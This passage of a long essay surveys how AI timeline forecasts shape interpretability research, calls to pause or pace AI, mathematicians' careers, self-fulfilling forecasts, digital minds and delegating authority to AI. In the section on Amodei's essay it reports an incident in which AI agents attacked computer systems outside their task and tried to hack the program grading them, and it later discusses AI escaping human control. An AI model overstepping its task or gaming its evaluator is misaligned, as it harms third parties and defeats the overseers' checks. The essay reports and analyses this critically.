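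Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread this evidence, some of which he had helped to find. He retrained the image model whose last layer had seemed hopeless to interpret, making ordinary improvements to its design but keeping the same size and training data. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also thinks that many apparently unrelated responses develop from one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

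From early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

Other work also suggests that interest in the longer programme has not disappeared from Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, not only at what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap did this research in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it ten days before Lindsey announced the new priorities.

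Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, calls his view a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, provides more formal evidence, including tests of whether written descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work convincing but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

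Readable neurons would remove one obstacle, but researchers would still have to explain how millions of them interact while an agent works for several hours. Google DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious methods by whether they help with practical tasks, and predicting when a neuron fires does not by itself explain why an agent attacked a website. Still, if Cammarata is right, progress was slow partly because researchers studied networks in the wrong way. That would give even researchers whose timelines had not changed a reason to put more effort into fully explaining networks.

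*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. It argues that if researchers always compare interpretability with methods that need fewer resources on practical tasks, only work that wins the comparison will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post also criticises methods that turn the model's activity into text, because researchers can't trace which part of the activity produced a description and the model may invent thoughts that were never there. Google DeepMind's team accepts that its approach might miss breakthroughs and thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it expects too many to do so without encouragement because they enjoy that work most.

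### Theorists who changed course and theorists who didn't

People who want a theory of intelligence itself also criticized the pragmatic turn. Richard Ngo, who is developing a theory of minds as coalitions of smaller agents, objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to choosing research by its expected effect within ten years. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before making their discoveries, how those discoveries would change the world.

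This challenges the rule of weighing each project's payoff by the chance of each timeline, because Ngo thinks nobody can estimate the payoff of the most important research. His argument doesn't depend on timelines being long. But we remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and many other people have followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. Newton and Darwin also had no deadline. Another commenter worried that this kind of curiosity had driven most AI progress and so had helped create the danger.

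Ngo also complains that much of AI safety has settled for small improvements and given up on solving the problem. One reply is that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people who pursue them do expect to reduce the risk a lot.

The best-known theory group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has taken a different path from Ngo. It worked for years on agent foundations, but Ngo says its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others no longer think fundamental progress of that sort is plausible. MIRI now has a governance team, which wants governments to stop dangerous AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

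MIRI's change could reflect a belief in short timelines, but pessimism about theory would explain it equally well. If a theory of safe AI would take fifty years to develop, it would come too late whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2050, and a theorist who believed this would have reason to seek more time in either case. The proposed halt accordingly has no end date and would last until AI development could go ahead without the risks.

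Vladimir Nesov expects automated research soon but still recommends work on theory, because he thinks AIs could finish what human theorists begin. Ngo, Nesov and MIRI therefore seem to disagree less about dates than about how useful an unfinished theory would be and whether anyone can finish it.

### Calls for a pause or a slower pace

Slowing AI down has become an agenda of its own for those who expect automated AI researchers soon. When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, they also called for an urgent pause or a much slower pace. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement between governments. They argue that companies are not on course to align such a system, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal its training method,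 and perhaps the model itself.

The AI Futures Project had been working on a long-term plan, *AI 2040*, well before that forecast, and the plan took most of the group's time for a year. Like *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but the group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also requires more openness from AI companies and spreads power among more companies and countries.

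*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal against runaway self-improvement, followed by a decade of alignment work. Life would still change very quickly during the delay, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid AI's risks if they want its benefits.

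The new forecast therefore made the AI Futures Project's request for a pause more urgent, but didn't prompt it. The request also depends on the belief that companies can't yet align such systems. Someone who thought alignment was nearly solved could accept the 2027 date and see no need for a pause.

The possibility of a successful pause should also affect other people's research. In the earlier invented example, theory became the better choice once the chance of early AI fell from 50% to about 34%. A one-in-three chance of a successful pause would be enough to make theory the better choice, provided that the pause shifted the probability of early AI to the later periods in proportion to their existing probabilities.

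In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he wants AI development to slow but not pause, and gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build better AI. The second is what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

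His plan has three parts:

- AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that each side complies.

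Amodei had already said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but short timelines alone had not persuaded him that a slowdown was worthwhile. He thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be worth having. For Amodei, the value of a delay depends on what researchers could do with it as well as on how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

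In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and an authoritarian state might build it first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the legislative proposals but objects that Amodei assumes, without much argument, that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If they can't, a somewhat slower race still leads towards disaster. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both expect AI to speed up its own development, so they disagree mostly about how hard alignment is and whether a pause could be enforced.

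Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse but doubts that AI companies should set their own speed. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a speed limit could protect its lead. This makes his essay weaker evidence about timelines than a decision against Anthropic's interests would be, though it doesn't show that he is insincere. Anthropic gave up some secrecy to outside evaluators, but a binding limit on its own progress would be a much larger sacrifice.

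### An agenda for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend that governments make society more resilient by preparing it to absorb harm from AI and recover. Governments would hire technical experts, collect reports of incidents and strengthen defences against threats such as cyberattacks and pandemics. Research would aim to reduce uncertainty about which risks are real.

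Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put many defences outside AI models. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for advertising or fraud, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies. If everyone depended on a handful of models, a flaw in one would affect everyone, and the companies that owned them would have a great deal of power.

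This puts them at odds with anyone who wants to slow AI by controlling a few leading companies. Their conflict with *AI 2040* is limited, because that plan also aims to spread power. The two sides could agree on better incident reporting and more expertise in government, but they would disagree about whether governments should prevent companies from training a more capable model.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise resilience because they think people can control AI mainly where they use it, so their case for it does not rest only on long timelines. The unexpectedly early arrival of an Automated Coder would not refute that view unless AI escaped human control soon afterwards. Kapoor also studies automated research closely, though he does not expect it to transform the economy soon. He helped run the test in which AI agents failed to do open-ended research.

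Economists who study AI adoption mostly need better data over longer periods. They want to know how many working hours involve AI, whether firms that reorganise around it recover their costs, and what happens to people who lose their jobs. A study that follows firms for five years is worth more if change is slow, because governments will still be able to use the results.

Even this unhurried research has some deadlines. METR found with programmers that researchers can't fairly compare working with and without AI once too few people are willing to work without it. So even economists who expect slow diffusion have a reason to collect some data now.

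### Young mathematicians reconsider their careers

Expectations about AI also affect who goes into research. In October 2026, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of early-career mathematicians. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that the survey began as a questionnaire for their department, where they planned to write a letter about the problems AI was causing. It then spread to nearly 60 institutions and collected 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

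About 70% of the young mathematicians surveyed said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics in the previous couple of months. More than three-quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation to do research. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected to find it harder to get an academic job.

Respondents' spending suggests that many feel they have little choice about using AI. More than half of those who used it in their research disliked doing so, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mostly because they feared falling behind in the competition to publish.

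The survey has serious limits, and who chose to answer matters more than how many did. If the 268 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 70% would be about five or six percentage points. But people passed the questionnaire around, and those most worried about AI had the most reason to answer it. If, for illustration, 1,000 people saw it and nobody who ignored it had changed their plans, the true share of those 1,000 would be 19%.

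The headline question also counts any fall in the chance of staying, so someone whose chance dropped from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, nevertheless treats the results as evidence that the field is dying. Enrolment figures and job records over the next few years would be much better evidence.

Respondents were probably reacting as much to what AI had already done as to any forecast. OpenAI had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Almost everyone answered before the company released hundreds more mathematical results on 6 October, and before Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. A new survey might well find more pessimism.

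Waiting for a reliable forecast would not have helped these students much. DeepTech reports that about a month before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050. An Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem independently for nearly twelve years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time as the proof.

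## Philosophical questions that depend on the timeline

Asking when AGI will arrive assumes that its arrival is a single event. Sarma and colleagues report that some AI researchers reject this assumption because AI's abilities are so uneven. The same system might program like an expert and fail at simple reasoning about physical objects. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range, but much worse work on tasks outside it. The researchers called the boundary of its abilities a "jagged technological frontier". If that frontier stays jagged, AI will overtake human experts at different tasks in different years, so no single year will mark the arrival of AGI.

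One response is to combine many abilities into a single score. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and others divided human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. A high score could be misleading. If the domains count equally, a system with full marks in nine of them and no long-term memory would score 90%, but it could replace few employees because it would forget what it had learned at work the day before.

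Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI is still a coherent target if it means expert-level performance on every task. It then arrives when AI catches up with people at the last task, however uneven its progress was before that. The date may not be very useful, though. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI matches human experts in these years:

| Kind of work | Share of the value of all work | AI matches experts |
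|---|---|---|
| Programming and AI research | 10% | 2028 |
| Other office work | 45% | 2033 |
| Physical work | 45% | 2050 |

In a future where AI can do its own research in 2028, most economically valuable work in 2033, and every task in 2050, forecasters could correctly date AGI to either 2033 or 2050, depending on which of the last two abilities they use to define it. So "when will AGI arrive?" has an answer once a forecaster picks a definition, but that choice can affect the date more than anything about the technology. AI's uneven abilities across fields also make it hard to tell how much progress remains. As Sarma and colleagues concede, a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left.

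Forecasters may also lack shared standards of evidence. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that young sciences go through a stage in which researchers disagree about which questions to ask, what counts as evidence and how to interpret it. More data may not settle such disagreements, because each side interprets the data differently. For example, two people might accept AI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but one might conclude that AI can think originally about anything, and the other that it can search well when a computer can check the answer.

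The comparison is only partly right. Forecasters share some standards, since they accept the same benchmark scores and most have moved their dates in the same direction. They disagree mainly about what those scores imply for work that nobody can score. Sarma and colleagues also call the situation a "Kuhnian crisis", but Kuhn used that term for a mature science whose shared framework has begun to fail, and AI forecasting has never had a shared framework.

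### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about AI, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can affect what they predict, because the people who build, fund and regulate AI read them.

Something similar happened with computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and ten years later he changed the period to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how "Moore's law" then became a plan. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip makers expected their rivals to keep up with it and feared falling behind if they didn't do the same. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that firms, investors and governments could plan for the same targets. A company that made equipment for chip factories, for example, could start designing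 a machine years before anyone ordered it.

Expectations can't fully explain Moore's law. The trend was almost thirty years old by the time of the 1994 roadmap, and no roadmap could have made chips improve faster than physics and engineering allowed. If Moore had predicted a tenfold improvement every year, firms would have missed the target and stopped believing in it.

Forecasts can also be self-defeating if they prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose AI would reach some milestone in 2040 if everyone expected it then, but a famous forecast persuades everyone to expect it in 2030. The actual date would depend on how people react to the forecast.

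| Effect of expecting the milestone one year earlier | Actual date if everyone expects 2030 | Type of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives a year earlier | 2030 | Fully self-fulfilling |
| It arrives six months earlier | 2035 | Partly self-fulfilling, but still wrong |
| None | 2040 | Wrong, with no effect |
| It arrives six months later | 2045 | Self-defeating |

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talented researchers, and make companies afraid that a rival will build it first. Companies' spending on AI, which some people treat as a forecast in its own right, is then partly a result of earlier forecasts. But the same forecast can also persuade governments to slow development. A forecast that AGI is far off can discourage investment or make governments complacent about safety.

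Moore's law mostly helped coordinate companies that depended on one another. AI forecasts could also help safety researchers and regulators coordinate, since they need to know when to be ready. But if companies are racing each other, a shared forecast mainly gives them a reason to hurry.

The *AI 2027* scenario shows how hard it is to predict which effect will be stronger. It describes superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, and its authors now want to delay that arrival. A reader in government might conclude that the United States should slow down, or that it should speed up to keep China from winning. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, but that doesn't show that it changed any decision.

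If a warning about AI persuades people to slow its development, it will look like a bad forecast. Forecasters who worry about starting a race could keep their dates private, but then the public would hear mostly from companies with products to sell. Announcing a later date than they believe would be dishonest and would mislead everyone, including safety researchers. It is better to publish conditional forecasts, with one date if nobody intervenes and another if governments adopt a particular policy. The AI Futures Project already publishes forecasts that assume no intervention. If a government then slows development, such a forecast has not failed, because its condition no longer holds. A conditional forecast could still encourage a race, but it makes clear that the date depends partly on what its readers do.

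### Whether AI could have experiences

An AI system that could suffer would matter morally for its own sake, whatever work it could do. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to benefit or suffer. The respondents were 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI or AI policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Respondents estimated whether and when digital minds would exist, how quickly their numbers would grow and how society would respond, and explained their reasoning.

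The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median chance that one would exist by 2025 was 4.5%, rising to 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by the end of the century.

The median date of 2050 allows for the possibility that digital minds never exist. On these figures, someone who assumes that they will exist one day should expect them in about 2038. That is when the median probability that they already exist reaches 36.5%, half of the 73% probability that they ever will.

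Various participants based their dates for digital minds partly on AI timelines. Some expected AGI soon and thought it would make digital minds much easier to create. One participant called the present "crunchtime" for both AGI and digital minds. So the estimated probability of digital minds rises fastest in the near future. It rises by 15.5 percentage points between 2025 and 2030, about as much as in the 50 years after 2050.

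Participants mostly expected AGI to come first, partly because a system may not need experiences to do valuable work. The median chance that digital minds would come before AGI was 27.5%, which is not so small compared with the 73% chance that they ever exist. Someone who held both views would think that digital minds, if they come at all, have a 38% chance of coming before AGI. Caviola and Saad suggest that participants may have been more confident about when AGI would arrive than about when AI would become conscious.

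These dates are less trustworthy than the AGI dates. Most participants had ties to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism. The specialists in AI and in digital minds put the chance of digital minds by 2040 at about 50%, compared with 35% for the philosophers and other academics and 15% for the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad point out that a larger survey of 582 AI researchers found similar figures, with a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 and 70% by 2100. But members of the American public also gave similar answers, as one would expect if nobody had much special knowledge.

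Short timelines seem to make the question of digital minds' moral status urgent. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median participant expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion people within five years of its creation and a trillion people within ten. If philosophers took ten years to agree that the first one was conscious, a great deal of harm could happen in that time.

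The same timelines leave little time to find the answer. Researchers can compare AI's work with a person's, but they have no agreed test for whether AI has experiences. Caviola and Saad also worry that people will decide after each advance that consciousness requires something more. One participant compared this to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating up. People who would have thought today's systems conscious if they had suddenly appeared ten years ago may have got used to them gradually.

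Short timelines make it urgent to decide how to treat AI systems without knowing whether they are conscious. People could mistreat conscious systems on an enormous scale or sacrifice human interests to protect systems that feel nothing, and both mistakes would be serious. Precautions that require little sacrifice make sense under this uncertainty, but more demanding ones are harder to justify.

Caviola and Saad asked about one precaution, a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of 65 participants thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time for better science and new institutions, and thought people could meanwhile benefit from AI without experiences. Opponents feared that computing power would build up during the ban, so that digital minds would later appear suddenly and in huge numbers.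 A ban would also prevent people from learning from a few early cases. To enforce it, governments would need to know which systems were conscious, which the ban is partly meant to give researchers time to find out.

### Responsibility for what AI does

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI experts on 30 October, opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He described machines as tools that feel neither joy nor pain. His main argument, though, was that if the law treated an AI system as a person, the people who built and used it could use that status to avoid responsibility, and anyone it harmed would have to confront a faceless entity.

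This argument would still largely hold if AI were conscious, because an AI that could suffer might still be unable to compensate anyone. But legal personhood doesn't always hide responsibility, since companies are legal persons and their victims can sue them. One of Caviola and Saad's participants suggested that giving AI some legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property, could protect people as well as AI. Much would depend on what the law still required of developers and owners.

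Leo XIV also argued that people must never delegate certain decisions. He gave the example of a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, who may become a mere piece of data. He said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control.

### Delegating tasks and delegating authority

Less than a month later, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making to delegate to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is self-driving cars. They say that if statistics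 show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes and distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which might be more efficient but would still deprive people of self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has mixed views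 about letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. He would accept limits on AI that builds its successors too autonomously, and a slower rollout where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

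Altman and Amodei have stated similar positions on government by AI, and both have called the idea of a handover "terrible". Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him. Their companies all sell AI that automates work, and they all benefit if the public trusts them.

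Amodei's distinction between delegating tasks and delegating authority is useful, but it needs a test for telling them apart. Someone who delegates a task to AI still sets the goal, judges the result and can take the job back. Delegating authority means giving up at least one of these powers and letting AI make decisions that bind other people. Designing a cancer drug is a task, but deciding who gets it when supply is short is an exercise of authority, even if AI would be equally good at both.

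The argument from self-driving cars therefore supports delegating tasks much more strongly than delegating authority. Injury statistics can be used to judge who drives best because nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, but there is no such measure for who sets taxes best, because people disagree about what taxes should achieve. Mills reports that in a 2024 essay Amodei imagined a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That would be a transfer of authority, even if the systems had learned their standards from people, as Amodei suggested they might.

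This distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because delegating many tasks can amount to delegating authority. An official who must approve 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. A person formally makes every decision, but hardly with the informed control that Leo XIV requires. Castro quotes a similar fear from historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could lose control this way without voting to give it up.

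AI research is the hardest case because a system given the task of training the next model may also determine how later models behave, including those that people rely on to check the system's work. A company that automated its research in 2027 could therefore give AI systems a good deal of authority years before any government considered whether they should have it.

Some people in the AI industry expect humans to hand over control to AI whether or not anyone wants it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule humanity but could see no other outcome once superintelligence exists. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), an article in The Harvard Crimson, reports on a lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who thinks this view is common because people find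 the outcome inevitable, not because they think it is good.

The belief that humans will inevitably lose control to AI can help make itself true, as can the expectation that AGI will arrive early. If everyone who could keep people in control thinks it is hopeless, nobody will try. The belief could still be correct, since competition might force a handover even if most people resisted. But agreement among people who have stopped trying is weak evidence for it.

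### Which questions can wait

If AI remains a tool that spreads slowly, people can postpone some of these questions until they have more experience with it. For example, they could see how well AI does at smaller jobs before debating whether a superintelligent system should ever govern. Other questions need answers now, because institutions already use AI to make decisions about people.

| Question | If AI stays a tool and spreads slowly | If AI automates AI research within a few years |
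|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for harm that AI causes? | Cannot wait | Cannot wait |
| Which decisions about life, liberty and force must people make? | Cannot wait | Cannot wait |
| How much may AI decide about its successors? | Can wait until it does more of the research | Needs an answer before companies automate the research |
| Should a superintelligent system ever govern? | Can wait | Needs at least a provisional answer |
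| How should people share income if few of them work? | Can wait until jobs begin to disappear | Needs plans in advance |
| Which AI systems have experiences? | May not be able to wait | Needs rules for acting without knowing |

Slow adoption doesn't necessarily make the question of whether AI systems have experiences less pressing. Whether a system can suffer depends on what kind of system it is, so it could suffer even if few businesses had found a use for it.

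Questions about autonomous weapons are among those that can't wait. Mills reports that in February Amodei said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Leo XIV urged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban. The two would still disagree about who may decide to kill even if AI made no further progress.

### Philosophy with a deadline

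In *The Silent Consensus*, a version of the lecture that gives his own views rather than OpenAI's, Ball (2026) argues that abstract questions about the long term matter even though something urgent happens every month. He expects officials to make much of AI policy during such emergencies. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that his team at OpenAI exists to work out how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency. Caviola and Saad likewise cite researchers who want preparations for digital minds to begin now and regulations to come before conscious AI.

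The argument for setting a deadline is that companies and governments will act on some view of these questions whether or not philosophers have answered them. A careful provisional answer in 2027 could therefore do more good than a better one in 2040.

A rushed answer, however, may become permanent. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants feared that early rules for AI safety would lead to laws and institutions that neglected digital minds and that later generations would find hard to undo. The deadline is also unreliable, because it comes from forecasts that have moved by decades in a few years, and governments might postpone it by slowing AI down. AI might also continue the philosophers' unfinished work, although METR found that current models are worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

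Leo XIV suggests that building institutions may be more urgent than doing more philosophy, because he thinks people already know many of the right principles but lack the means to apply them. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his call for shared standards, independent oversight and "clear mechanisms of accountability". His argument is persuasive for suspect lists and weapons, where people know what they want to prevent, but less so for digital minds, because an institution can't protect conscious systems without some view of which systems are conscious.

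Hospital ethics committees face a similar problem. They have to decide how to treat a patient tonight, although philosophers still disagree about what makes a life worth living. Some philosophers could likewise help write provisional rules for AI while others continue to work on consciousness or legitimacy without a deadline. The less time people have to write those rules, the more important it is to be able to reverse them. Short timelines therefore favour permissions that expire over permanent grants of rights or power to AI.
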